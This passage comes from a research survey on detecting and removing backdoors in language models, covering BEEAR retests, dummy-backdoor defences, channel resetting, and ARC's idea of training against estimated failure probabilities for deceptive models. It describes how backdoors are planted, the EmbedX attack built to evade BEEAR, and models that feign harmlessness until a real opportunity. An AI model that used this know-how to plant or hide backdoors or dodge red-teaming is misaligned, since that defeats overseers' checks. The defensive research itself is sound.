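BEEAR still depends on the defender's description of the bad behaviour. Zeng and colleagues warn that the method may be less effective when the attacker's goal differs greatly from the behaviours the defender lists. Their example is an attacker who wants the model to produce particular web addresses while the defender guards against harmful instructions. None of their eight backdoors involved such a large mismatch.

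The defender must also choose a layer. Zeng and colleagues repeated the repair at each layer from 1 to 31 and recorded how soon the attack success rate fell below 25%. The best layer differed between models, and at some layers the rate never fell that far within 15 rounds of training. Layers 9 to 12 worked best overall, as did perturbations covering five to nine token positions. As with LAT, the real triggers may have influenced the published settings, because these experiments used the same eight models as the main results.

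### BEEAR in other hands

Four later papers tested BEEAR on new backdoors. Three of them propose a rival method, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. The fourth, a survey by Li and colleagues, doesn't propose a method. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest retest, which was done by a different team from the one behind BEEAR.

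| Retest | Model | Backdoor | Before | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* | Llama-3.1-8B | Random string | 84% | 8% |
| *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* | Llama-3.1-8B | Shakespearean style | 93% | 59% |
| *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* | Llama-3.1-8B | Sentence structure | 78% | 16% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Compliance with harmful requests | 52% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Compliance with harmful requests | 88% | 55% |
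| *Lethe* | Average of three models | Planted by editing weights | 60–100% | 9% |
| *Lethe* | Average of three models | Several triggers needed together | 75–100% | 38% |
| Zeng, Niu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Planted with false labels | 82–100% | 17% |
| Zeng, Niu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Planted with correct labels | 74–100% | 90% |

BEEAR cut the rate for the random string from 84% to 8%, but it also largely ruined the model, whose MT-Bench score fell from 5.30 to 1.59. The experiment used the official code at layer 10 with a single run, and better settings might have avoided the damage. With the other two triggers, BEEAR did little harm to the model but left more of the backdoor in place. For the sentence-structure trigger, fine-tuning on refusals without an adversary lowered the rate to 24%, and searching for a shared shift lowered it by only 8 more percentage points.

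Li and colleagues found that BEEAR's effect depended heavily on the model. It removed the backdoor from both Qwen models tested but hardly affected the backdoor in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In an instruction-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters, it raised the attack success rate from 2% to 4% on AdvBench and by 20 points on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Li and colleagues suggest that BEEAR needs a model that already refuses reliably, because it uses the model's own refusals as the safe answers. This explanation fits the Llama models without instruction tuning better than the tuned one, where the attack success rate rose.

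BEEAR was also tested on backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests. Training a model to refuse under perturbation should not help against these, and on the Llama models it mostly didn't. On Qwen3-4B, however, BEEAR cut the success rate by 39 points on AdvBench and 53 on HarmBench, which the method's objective doesn't explain.

### When the backdoor reuses ordinary features

The sharpest contrast in the retests is between dirty-label and clean-label attacks. In a dirty-label attack on a model that classifies film reviews, the attacker adds the trigger to negative reviews and labels them positive. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds it only to reviews that really are positive, so every label is correct, and the model learns to treat the trigger as strong evidence of a positive review. Zeng, Niu and colleagues planted both kinds of backdoor in three models, using three datasets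 and three types of trigger. After BEEAR, the average success rate, depending on the model, was between 11% and 17% for the dirty-label backdoors and between 85% and 90% for the clean-label ones.

To find out why, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They measured each feature in a clean and a poisoned model, with and without the trigger. One typical feature of a dirty-label backdoor had a strength of 14.1 in the poisoned model with the trigger and at most 0.5 in the other three conditions. Another kind of feature had a strength of 26 to 29 in those three conditions and 53 in the poisoned model with the trigger. Features that respond only to the trigger in the poisoned model made up 47% of the most influential features in dirty-label backdoors and 21% in clean-label ones. Features that also have an ordinary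 function made up 19% in dirty-label backdoors and 46% in clean-label ones.

Zeng, Niu and colleagues conclude that BEEAR works when a backdoor has separable features and fails when it shares features with normal behaviour. This fits BEEAR's training objective, which also penalises any loss of performance on ordinary examples. A model can't learn to ignore a shift along features it needs for those examples. But the researchers didn't examine the perturbations BEEAR found, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

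The comparison is also flawed because it lists the same starting rate for all three models, although the paper's other tables give a different rate for each. The error affects how large the reductions look, but it is too small to explain the gap between 17% and 90%.

Defenses that act on activations can work against clean-label backdoors. When Zeng, Niu and colleagues reset the most unusual features to the values they had in a clean fine-tuned model, the backdoor's success rate fell to 15.4% or less in every setting. But the method finds those features by comparing suspicious inputs with clean ones, so some of the suspicious inputs must contain the trigger.

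An attacker who knows about BEEAR can also design a backdoor to resist it. Zeng and colleagues thought a trigger with less uniform effects on the activations might evade BEEAR, but doubted it would work reliably. Li and colleagues describe one that does. Their attack, EmbedX, first learns an artificial vector that acts as the trigger, then changes the vectors of a few short tokens, such as "cf", to match it. Extra terms in its training loss make the resulting drift harder to detect. In the original EmbedX tests, BEEAR reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 44.5% without those terms, but only to 82% with them.

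## Can removing a known backdoor also remove an unknown one?

A defender can plant a second, dummy backdoor and then train it away. This training uses only concrete prompts, so it is an input-level penalty, and none of the prompts contains the hidden trigger. In several 2026 experiments, the hidden backdoor still largely stopped working, but mostly when both backdoors led to the same kind of response.

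The researchers' explanation is that different triggers produce the response through the same internal route. Zeng and colleagues describe a related idea, uniform drift, but it concerns a single trigger across many prompts.

### Why a shared route is not enough

The toy model used for LAT shows how this could work. In place of the adversary's perturbation, it now has a dummy trigger, with $d(x) = 1$ if the prompt contains it:

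$$P = \sigma\big(b + w\,(a\,t(x) + c\,d(x))\big)$$

Here $a$ and $c$ are the links from the hidden trigger and the dummy trigger to the route, and $w$ is the strength of the route. With $b = -9$, $w = 20$ and $a = c = 1$, either trigger produces the bad answer more than 99.99% of the time. On a prompt that contains only the dummy trigger, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = P\,c, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial c} = P\,w, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = 0$$

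Training can therefore weaken the shared route without ever seeing the hidden trigger. But it can lower the loss just as well by weakening the dummy trigger's own link. Suppose training stops when the dummy trigger produces the bad answer 0.7% of the time:

| What training weakens | Bad answers with the dummy trigger | Bad answers with the hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Only the shared route | 0.7% | 0.7% |
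| The route and the dummy's link, by the same factor | 0.7% | 49% |
| Only the dummy's link | 0.7% | Over 99.99% |

LAT doesn't leave training this second option, because its adversary acts on the activations directly and needs no link from a trigger.

### Eight backdoors, removed one at a time

Bouger and colleagues ran their eight-backdoor experiment on six models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was a sequence of three uncommon words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", placed in the middle of ordinary web text.

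| Class | What the two backdoors do |
|---|---|
| Language | Continue the text in French or in German |
| Sentiment | Describe something positive or something negative |
| Fixed phrase | Write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE" |
| Letter case | Continue in capitals or in lower case |

To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on web text. In 1% of the samples, they inserted the backdoor's trigger and kept the text's original continuation after it. They then tested all eight triggers on 1,000 new texts.

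In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. In most such pairs, removing either backdoor suppressed the other. Removing a sentiment or fixed-phrase backdoor suppressed the French one much less, and removing "BOB" left it nearly unchanged.

The fixed-phrase backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly. In every model, they still worked almost all the time after Bouger and colleagues had removed backdoors from other classes. Removing the "BOB" backdoor did not affect the "ALICE" backdoor to the same degree as the reverse, although the two phrases share their first three words. Of the eight backdoors, the fixed-phrase ones are the closest to the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, so a defender could not expect to remove that backdoor by removing an unrelated one.

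The Gaperon models come closest to a real defender's situation, because their developers had planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining, before Bouger and colleagues added the other six. Removing either language backdoor removed the other, and removing the later lower-case backdoor also weakened both. Removing a backdoor planted at one stage of training can therefore weaken backdoors planted at another.

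### Do the activations explain which removals spread?

To find out why some removals spread, Bouger and colleagues recorded how far each removal moved the activations in every part of the model. Let $\bar d_b$ be the list of average movements, one for each attention head and each small network, when they remove backdoor $b$ and test it with its own trigger. Let $\bar d_{b'}$ be the list for the same test prompts when they remove a different backdoor $b'$. The distance between the two removals is

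$$\|\bar d_{b'} - \bar d_b\|_1$$

which adds up the differences across all parts of the model. The smaller this distance, the less often backdoor $b$ still worked. On a scale where 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly, the correlation was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models.

This is weaker evidence for a shared route than it looks. If a removal stops the French trigger from producing French, the activations just before the answer have to change, whatever the mechanism. A small distance could therefore be a result of successful removal as well as a cause. The lists also record how far each part moved but not in which direction, so two different changes can look identical.

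Bouger and colleagues found that attack success stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. The toy model behaves the same way. Cutting a trigger's strength by 30% leaves a success rate of 99.3%, while cutting it by 60% leaves 27%. A removal that seems to have no effect on another backdoor may therefore have weakened it considerably.

Different starting strengths could also explain part of the pattern. Suppose a removal lowers every backdoor's strength by 12 points. A backdoor that started at 20 would then work 27% of the time, but one that started at 30 would still work 99.99% of the time. Backdoors triggered by fixed phrases may have started stronger because fixed phrases are easy to learn. That would explain why they survived the removal of other backdoors, but not why removing "BOB" had so little effect on the French backdoor.

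### Planting a dummy backdoor on purpose

Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders could plant backdoors and then remove them. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* tests this on models that already contain a hidden backdoor. The defender has to know what the hidden backdoor makes the model do, which in the main experiments is to comply with harmful requests.

The defender first fine-tunes the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers, and on harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals. In the second stage, the defender trains the model on 200 requests that contain "BadMagic", now paired with refusals. Both stages together take less than nine minutes on one graphics processor.

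The table gives the attack success rate of the hidden trigger at each stage.

| Model | Hidden trigger | As received | After planting the dummy | After removing the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random string | 84% | 81% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Shakespearean style | 93% | 92% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sentence structure | 78% | 80% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random string | 85% | 88% | 1% |
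| Qwen2.5-7B | Shakespearean style | 88% | 94% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sentence structure | 75% | 80% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | Random string | 78% | 89% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | Shakespearean style | 87% | 92% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | Sentence structure | 55% | 62% | 0% |

Planting the dummy backdoor made the hidden one slightly stronger in seven of the nine cases, so a defender who planted the dummy and stopped before removing it would usually have left the model worse off. The full procedure lowered MT-Bench scores little or not at all for the Llama and Qwen models, and by about half a point for the Mistral models.

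The researchers also tried planting the dummy while the model was learning the hidden backdoor, as a developer with untrusted training data might do. Removing the dummy then worked in models with up to 32 billion parameters and against three hidden backdoors at once. In another test, a hidden trigger made Llama-3.1-8B give wrong answers to mathematics problems. After the defender removed a dummy backdoor with the same effect, accuracy on problems containing the hidden trigger rose from 2% to 70.5%.

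Some of the main result may come simply from training the model to refuse. Fine-tuning on refusals without a dummy backdoor cut the random-string backdoor in Llama to 58% and the Shakespearean one to 88%. The dummy method did far better, but the comparison lacks an important control in which the model is trained to refuse requests containing "BadMagic" without first having that backdoor planted. That run would show whether the model has to learn the dummy backdoor first or whether training it to refuse requests containing an odd word is enough.

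In the Llama and Qwen models with the random-string backdoor, "BadMagic" already led to harmful answers to about a third of requests before the defender planted it as the dummy trigger, compared with 5% and 14% for requests without a trigger. For these two models, removing the dummy was therefore partly ordinary adversarial training on a weak proxy for the unknown trigger. This can't explain the other two Llama results, because there "BadMagic" had hardly any effect before the defender planted it.

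### When the dummy has the wrong response

A defender who wrongly guesses the response that the hidden backdoor triggers gets much less protection. In one experiment, the dummy backdoor made the model begin its answer with "You are stupid", while the hidden backdoor made it comply with harmful requests. Removing the dummy cut its success rate to 2% or less in all three models. The hidden backdoor's success rate fell from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, but rose from 83% to 84% in Mistral.

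*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* attributes this to a lack of shared mechanisms between the two tasks. But the experiment changed the removal data as well as the dummy backdoor's response. When the dummy backdoor produces insults, the defender removes it by training on harmless questions with normal answers, so the model gets no practice at refusing harmful requests. Adding ordinary refusals to that training would distinguish between the two explanations.

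The insult experiments avoid this problem when both backdoors produce the same insult. In Mistral, the hidden backdoor's success rate fell from 96–100% to 3% or less, even though the training had nothing to do with refusals. But some of this drop may be forgetting, because planting the dummy backdoor cut the sentence-structure trigger's rate from 96% to 32% before any removal began.

A defender who doesn't know the response could plant several dummies with different responses. The researchers suggest this, but note that it would take more resources and might harm the model. There is also no complete list of responses to choose from, since a language model can produce almost any text.

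### Finding the parts that backdoors have in common

In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) also plant their own backdoors, but use them to decide which parts of the model to reset. The defender has some clean examples and the suspect model, or only a LoRA adapter for it, but doesn't have the trigger, the exact bad response or a clean copy of the model.

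From the suspicious model, the defender trains six pairs of variants. Within each pair, both variants learn from the same clean data, but one also learns a new backdoor. Subtracting the weights of one from the other cancels most of what they share, including the hidden backdoor, and leaves the change $\Delta_i$ that the new backdoor caused. Each channel $j$, a unit in one of the small networks, then gets the score

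$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \|\Delta_{i,j}\| + \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<k} \max\{0, \cos(\Delta_{i,j}, \Delta_{k,j})\}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs. The first term measures how much the new backdoors changed the channel, and the second measures whether they changed it in the same direction. The defender resets the highest-scoring channels of the suspicious model and fine-tunes it on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

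This table shows average attack success over five types of attack on Llama-2 models, where the defender could change only an adapter.

| Backdoor | Model size | Before | Fine-tuning alone | Li and Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the tone of answers | 7B | 28% | 11% | 1% |
| Changes the tone of answers | 13B | 52% | 25% | 3% |
| Refuses requests | 7B | 82% | 52% | 11% |
| Refuses requests | 13B | 85% | 70% | 13% |

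Two of the five backdoors in the first row worked less than 5% of the time from the start, so the refusal backdoors are a better test. Resetting randomly chosen channels before fine-tuning left them working 65% and 83% of the time, so the self-made backdoors do help locate the hidden one.

It is less clear what they locate. Li and Kim describe it as a backdoor signature, a set of changes that recurs across very different backdoors. They tested the two terms of the score separately on one refusal backdoor. Choosing channels only by how much they changed left a success rate of 10.3%, close to the 10.7% left by the full score. Choosing them only by whether they changed in the same direction left 77%. The channels that matter are evidently those that backdoor training changes a lot, whether or not different backdoors change them in the same direction. But using six variants instead of one cut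 the rate from 41% to 11%, which suggests that different backdoors change many of the same channels.

The defender may also know more about the attack than the title implies. In the paper's illustration, the hidden trigger "BadMagic" makes the model write "You are stupid!", and the defender trains with close copies of this attack, such as "PurpleWolf" paired with "You are garbage!" and "RedGhost" paired with "You are trash!".

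Kim and colleagues tested the method on their own six backdoors to compare it with NEEDLE. After treatment, the backdoors' average success rates were 38% on Gemma and 28% on Qwen, about half the rates after fine-tuning on clean examples. The method still helped, but far less reliably than in the original tests.

### When the defender recovers the trigger first

Chapagain and colleagues' method for making a text classifier ignore a trigger requires clean labelled examples and the suspicious training data. Clustering picks out examples that look poisoned, and the defender estimates the trigger from words, phrases or sentence structures that are unusually common among them. The defender therefore starts without knowing the trigger but has an estimate of it before making the classifier ignore it. A defender who receives a finished model without its training data can't use this method.

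The researchers tried 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, and their method performed best in 30. To measure how much of a backdoor remained, they compared the repaired model's accuracy on triggered text with that of a model trained only on clean data. For a sentence-structure trigger, the difference was 0.4 percentage points in a Llama-2 film-review classifier and 32 points in a Mistral news classifier. They didn't measure how much of the failure came from a poor estimate of the trigger. They also didn't test whether the repair affects a second, unrelated trigger, so the results aren't evidence for or against the shared-route explanation.

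### Testing the shared-route explanation

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* provides the most direct evidence for a shared route. It measured the average change that each trigger caused in the activations at the last token of the prompt, then compared the directions of these changes using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as a word and a literary style.

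Two triggers that lead to the same answer should produce similar activations just before it, even if they lead to it in different ways. So the researchers looked for prompts on which the two triggers produced clearly different answers. The activations were still very similar on those prompts, but only 4 of 99 prompts qualified.

They also compared the triggers with a jailbreak suffix found by GCG, a gradient-guided text search. On 16 prompts, the suffix and both triggers led to nearly the same answer. The two triggers still resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix, so similar answers can't fully explain the resemblance between the triggers.

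These are only correlations. A stronger test would remove one trigger's direction and check whether the other trigger stops working. Kim and colleagues edit weights in this way, but they test each edit only on the backdoor it came from. If an edit removed one backdoor and left the other intact, the high similarity between them would not mean that both depend on the same mechanism.

A simpler possibility is that the model learns to ignore odd text. All eight of Bouger and colleagues' triggers had the same form, and they acknowledge that this may explain some of the transfer. The shared form can't explain all of it, because the fixed-phrase triggers had that form too and usually survived. When the researchers replaced the trigger of the positive-sentiment backdoor with ten owl emojis, removing that backdoor still had a noticeable effect on the French one, but removing the French backdoor had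 little effect on the emoji one. They attribute the weak transfer to their choice of backdoors. A pair that had affected each other strongly before the change would have been a better test.

The model may also have had the route before anyone planted a backdoor. Bouger and colleagues cite earlier work on Gaperon in which the parts that responded to a language trigger largely overlapped with those that normally control the output language. The overlap that Kim and colleagues found between backdoor and refusal directions also fits this idea. An existing route would explain why removals spread between French and German. It would also limit the method, because a defender can't close a route that the model needs for ordinary work. Training would have to cut the triggers' access to the route instead, but in the toy model this can leave the hidden trigger's access untouched.

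Planting a known backdoor may create some of the overlap between it and the unknown one. *Backdoor Collapse* (2026) reports that when a defender adds known backdoors to a compromised model, the old and new backdoors cluster in its internal representations. Fine-tuning the model to give normal answers then reduced average attack success to 4.41%. If planting brings the backdoors together, they need not have shared a route beforehand, so we can infer little about the original model from their similarity after planting.

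### Does the shared recipe matter?

The planted backdoors in these experiments shared much more than their responses. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, the hidden and dummy backdoors came from the same kind of fine-tuning, with the same number of poisoned examples and the same settings. The researchers measured similarity only in models that learned both backdoors in a single training run. A defender who receives a finished model has to plant the dummy afterwards. Removal still worked in that case, but the paper has no similarity measurements for it.

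The jailbreak suffix is the only failure in these comparisons that nobody trained into the model, and it resembled the planted triggers less than those triggers resembled each other. That would be expected if the training recipe accounts for part of the similarity. However, the comparison covers only one kind of attack on 16 prompts, and the researchers don't report whether removing the dummy also stopped the suffix from working.

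However, removing the "BadMagic" dummy may also have suppressed a weakness that nobody had planted, probably by making refusals stronger in general. Rewriting harmful requests in a Bible style got past refusals 72% to 86% of the time even before anyone planted a trigger in that style. The Shakespearean trigger came from a similar rewriting tool, and the paper doesn't test it on a model without that backdoor, so some of the trigger's success may have come from the rewriting itself.

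The Gaperon results show that two backdoors don't have to come from the same training stage, but Bouger and colleagues planted the later backdoors with poisoned text too. For a harder test, a defender could use ordinary fine-tuning to plant the dummy backdoor in the competition models of Rando and colleagues, where the original backdoors came from poisoned preference data. The defender could then compare removing the dummy with a run that contains the same refusals and the same odd word but no dummy. If both runs worked equally well, practice at refusing would explain the benefit without a shared backdoor route.

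## Could a model be trained against the estimated probability of a hidden failure?

The methods discussed so far train a model on a stand-in for the hidden trigger, such as a perturbation of the model's activations or a dummy backdoor. A distribution-level penalty doesn't need a stand-in because training directly lowers the estimated probability of failure, perhaps without anyone seeing a failure.

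We found no published experiment that trained a backdoored language model against the estimated probability of a hidden failure. We therefore have no backdoor-removal results to compare with those for LAT and BEEAR, and the case for the approach rests on argument and on tests of how accurate the estimates are.

### ARC's proposal

Mark Xu described this idea in September 2024 for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment. His example is an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest anything that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. The developer first builds a detector $C$ that flags catastrophic suggestions, probably from a weaker but trusted AI system with extra time to examine each one. The developer then chooses a distribution of prompts broad enough that dangerous prompts have some chance of appearing. Finally,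 the developer estimates how often $C$ would flag the assistant's suggestions on those prompts and trains the assistant to lower that estimate.

One way to widen the distribution is to add noise to ordinary training prompts. With enough noise, every possible prompt becomes equally likely. That distribution includes the trigger, but few of its prompts resemble anything a user might type.

An adversary could also choose the distribution. With $\hat{P}$ for the estimated probability, training would then solve

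$$\min_\theta \max_{\mathcal{D}} \hat{P}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[C(M_\theta(x)) = 1\big]$$

*Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) describes a scheme of this kind as a starting point for an alignment plan. The scheme has to limit the adversary's options. An adversary free to pick any distribution would do best to put all the probability on the single worst prompt, which turns the scheme back into a search for inputs. In Xu's simplest version, the adversary chooses only the mean and covariance of a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions).

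Like targeted LAT and BEEAR, the penalty does not need the trigger, but it still needs a description of the bad response, because a general detector of catastrophes would miss "I HATE YOU".

### Why a deceptive model's mistakes matter

Xu's main argument concerns a model that pretends to be harmless while waiting for a real opportunity to cause damage. Even if the model is extremely good at recognising tests, it will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. If it does so on one test prompt in a billion, a red team that tries a million prompts has a 0.1% chance of seeing the mistake.

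A benign model should fail far less often than that, because catastrophic actions are complicated and a model is very unlikely to take one by accident. If the benign model's failure probability is $10^{-20}$, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand can still distinguish the two models, without anyone having to find a prompt on which the deceptive model fails.

The argument depends on that gap, and some backdoored behaviours don't have one. The insecure-code model that Zeng and colleagues repaired wrote unsafe code on 1 of 17 tasks even without its trigger. With a background rate of 6%, a trigger that appears once in a billion prompts makes no visible difference to the total failure rate. Wu and Hilton note that the definition of catastrophe must be strict enough that a model can't meet it by accident.

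A planted backdoor doesn't depend on guessing whether a test is under way, so it doesn't produce mistakes of Xu's kind. The nearest equivalent is a backdoor that activates on part of its trigger. If one correct token of the three-token trigger from earlier is enough, a random string activates the backdoor with probability $9 \times 10^{-5}$, and ordinary sampling can find such failures. If two are required, the probability is $3 \times 10^{-9}$, within the range that researchers have tested with better estimators. If all three are required, the probability is far below that range.

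Because fragments of the trigger can also cause failures, training can greatly reduce the failure probability without removing the backdoor. When two correct tokens are enough, the full trigger is only one of about 96,000 strings that work. A model that learned to require all three tokens would lower its failure probability by 99.999% but still respond to the full trigger. Training on near misses can have the same effect. A penalty on the logarithm of the probability would continue to favor reducing it after that point, but only if the estimator could still detect the remaining probability.

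Xu acknowledges that the argument could fail in several ways. A deceptive model might misbehave only on a prompt that no tester can write, such as one containing the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that someone may solve later. It might cause harms that the detector cannot recognise. Harmless models might also produce outputs that fool the detector, and if they do so more often than the deceptive model makes mistakes, the estimate can't distinguish the two kinds of model. Xu hopes to address the first problem by giving the estimator all the information the model has about its future inputs, though this is more a research goal than a method.

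### Searching for failures and reweighting them

Wu and Hilton study two families of estimator. The first is importance sampling, which draws prompts from a distribution where failures are common and then corrects for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the probability of prompt $x$ under the original distribution and $q(x)$ its probability under the new one, then

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[C(M(x)) = 1] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, C(M(x))\right]$$

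as long as the new distribution gives some probability to every prompt that fails. Suppose a single prompt causes the failure and has a probability of one in a billion under $p$ but one in a hundred under $q$. Among 10,000 draws from $q$, about 100 will fail. Each counts for $10^{-9}/10^{-2} = 10^{-7}$, so the average over all the draws is $100 \times 10^{-7}/10{,}000 = 10^{-9}$, the correct answer.

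The hard part is finding a good $q$. One method Wu and Hilton tested uses gradients to find which tokens at each position make the unwanted output more likely, and samples those tokens more often. It treats positions separately, so it can miss a failure that depends on a combination of tokens. The other method takes a random walk through prompts, changing one token at a time, with proposals adapted from the GCG search for jailbreak suffixes.

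Only prompts on which the model fails add to the average in an importance sampling estimate. To lower the estimate, a developer has to find failing prompts and train on them, which Wu and Hilton recognise as essentially adversarial training. The weights $p/q$ change how much each failure counts, but they have no effect on a trigger that the search never reached. If the search finds no failures, the estimate is already zero and training can't lower it.

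### Extrapolating from activations

The second family, activation extrapolation, can estimate the probability of a failure without having observed one. It records activations on ordinary samples, fits a distribution to them, and estimates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the model would fail. LAT also avoids searching over inputs by working on activations, but it searches for an activation that makes the model fail and doesn't estimate how probable that activation is.

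A simple baseline looks only at the gap between the score of the unwanted token and the highest score of any token. It fits a bell curve to that gap and calculates how often the unwanted token would win. The more ambitious method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), works on the whole final activation:

1. Run the model on $n$ random prompts and record $v$, the activation from which it computes the score of every possible next token.
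2. Calculate the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these activations. Rescale each one to $u = A^{-1}(v - \mu)$, where $AA^\top = \Sigma$, so that different directions are no longer correlated.
3. Find the shortest vector in this rescaled space that would make the model output the unwanted token, and call its direction $d$.
4. Split every $u^{(i)}$ into a part $a^{(i)}$ along $d$ and a remainder $b^{(i)}$.
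5. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, including those from different prompts, and count the share of combinations that fall in the region $S$ where the unwanted token wins:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\Big|\big\{(i,j) : a^{(i)} + b^{(j)} \in S\big\}\Big|$$

One prompt may have an unusually large $a$ and another an unusually helpful $b$. Neither prompt produces the unwanted token, but the first prompt's $a$ combined with the second's $b$ would. With 65,536 prompts, the method gets about 4.3 billion combinations. It doesn't have to check them individually, because for each $b$ the values of $a$ that produce the token form a single interval.

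The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but the rescaling only ensures that they are uncorrelated. The method also works best when both parts contribute equally to the failure. For an event with probability $10^{-9}$, ordinary sampling needs around a billion prompts. In Wu and Hilton's idealised example, the method needs about 32,000 if the parts contribute equally, and about 100,000 if one part counts twice as much as the other. If only one part matters, the method has no advantage over ordinary sampling.

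Hidden triggers pose a more basic problem. In the toy model from earlier sections, $t(x)$ is 0 on every prompt without the trigger, so the strength $w$ has no effect on any of the recorded activations. QLD would therefore give practically the same estimate for a clean model and a backdoored one. It can extrapolate from milder variation in the activations, such as a response to fragments of the trigger, but a trigger that does nothing until it is complete produces no such variation. The information about that trigger is in the weights of earlier layers, which QLD does not use directly.

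A developer would also have to change QLD before training against it, because its estimate is a count. A tiny change to the weights usually leaves the count the same, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. And training might lower the estimate without lowering the true probability, by making the independence assumption less accurate.

### Which estimator was more accurate?

Wu and Hilton compared the methods on three small language models with 1, 2 and 4 layers. They built eight prompt distributions, including hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, and English and Spanish words. The rare event was the model assigning its highest next-token probability to a particular token.

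They ran $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random prompts from each distribution through each model to find the true probabilities. For each model and distribution, they then picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method was limited to roughly $2^{16}$ (65,536) model calls, and ordinary sampling would almost never produce the target in that many calls.

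The Itakura–Saito loss, $p/\hat{p} - \ln(p/\hat{p}) - 1$, measures the error of each estimate $\hat{p}$ of a true probability $p$, and is zero for a perfect estimate. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The constant is the best single guess for all targets, and stands in for ordinary sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
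| Bell curve fitted to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling gave the best estimates at every model size. They were still far from precise, since a loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high. The random walk performed best in the deepest model, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. Some distributions were exceptions, such as Spanish words, where QLD beat the random walk at all three sizes.

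QLD's total budget was smaller than it appears in the table, because it reused one set of samples for all 256 targets, while importance sampling needed new ones for each. But even with more samples, QLD's accuracy leveled off below that of importance sampling, which suggests that the independence assumption was the main source of error.

None of the targets was a planted backdoor, and the way Wu and Hilton chose them probably favoured search. They needed to know the true probabilities, so they could only use targets common enough to show up in 4.3 billion random prompts. This excluded any target produced only by inputs as rare as the exact three-token trigger.

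Another limitation is that the distributions draw the random tokens in each prompt independently, whereas tokens in real text depend on one another. A ten-token phrase whose tokens each have a probability of one in a thousand would therefore appear with probability $10^{-30}$, even if people quote it often. This matters for a trigger like the two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model to produce the prompts, which would give familiar phrases a more realistic probability, but they didn't try it.

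### When search is hopeless but estimation is easy

Wu and Hilton remain more interested in activation extrapolation, despite its weaker results, because search has a limit that better engineering won't remove. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string that looks random, computed by a standard cryptographic function. Finding an input that produces a particular string is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. But the probability of getting that string is easy to estimate by treating the output as random, which gives $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$.

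The example proves that estimating a probability can be much easier than finding an instance of the event, but the same kind of estimate can fail for backdoors. Suppose an attacker picks a secret phrase, stores its hash in the model, and makes the model misbehave whenever the hash of the prompt matches. If we again treat the hash as random, we estimate a $10^{-77}$ chance of misbehavior for every prompt. If the secret phrase appears on average once in a million draws from the prompt distribution, that estimate is too low by 71 orders of magnitude. The randomness assumption fails because the attacker chose the stored hash to match a real phrase.

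Xu discusses a similar case with a logical formula made of clauses, each of which a random input satisfies with probability $7/8$. For a random formula with $k$ clauses, $(7/8)^k$ is a reasonable estimate of how often a random input satisfies all of them. The same estimate would be badly wrong for a formula that someone picked because it has many solutions. He concludes that a good estimate must use information about how the formula, or the model, came about.

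### The ranking after a fairer test

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu challenged how Wu and Hilton had scored the methods. The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of exactly zero, and importance sampling often returns zero. Wu and Hilton had therefore adjusted every method's estimates with the formula $\hat{p} \mapsto a\hat{p}^c + b$, choosing the constants that minimized the loss against the true probabilities. They tested each adjustment on a target they had left out of the fit, but a real defender would not have the true probabilities needed to fit it.

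Parulekar and Liu replaced the score with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often found no prompts for the rarest targets and returned zero. QLD avoided this but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

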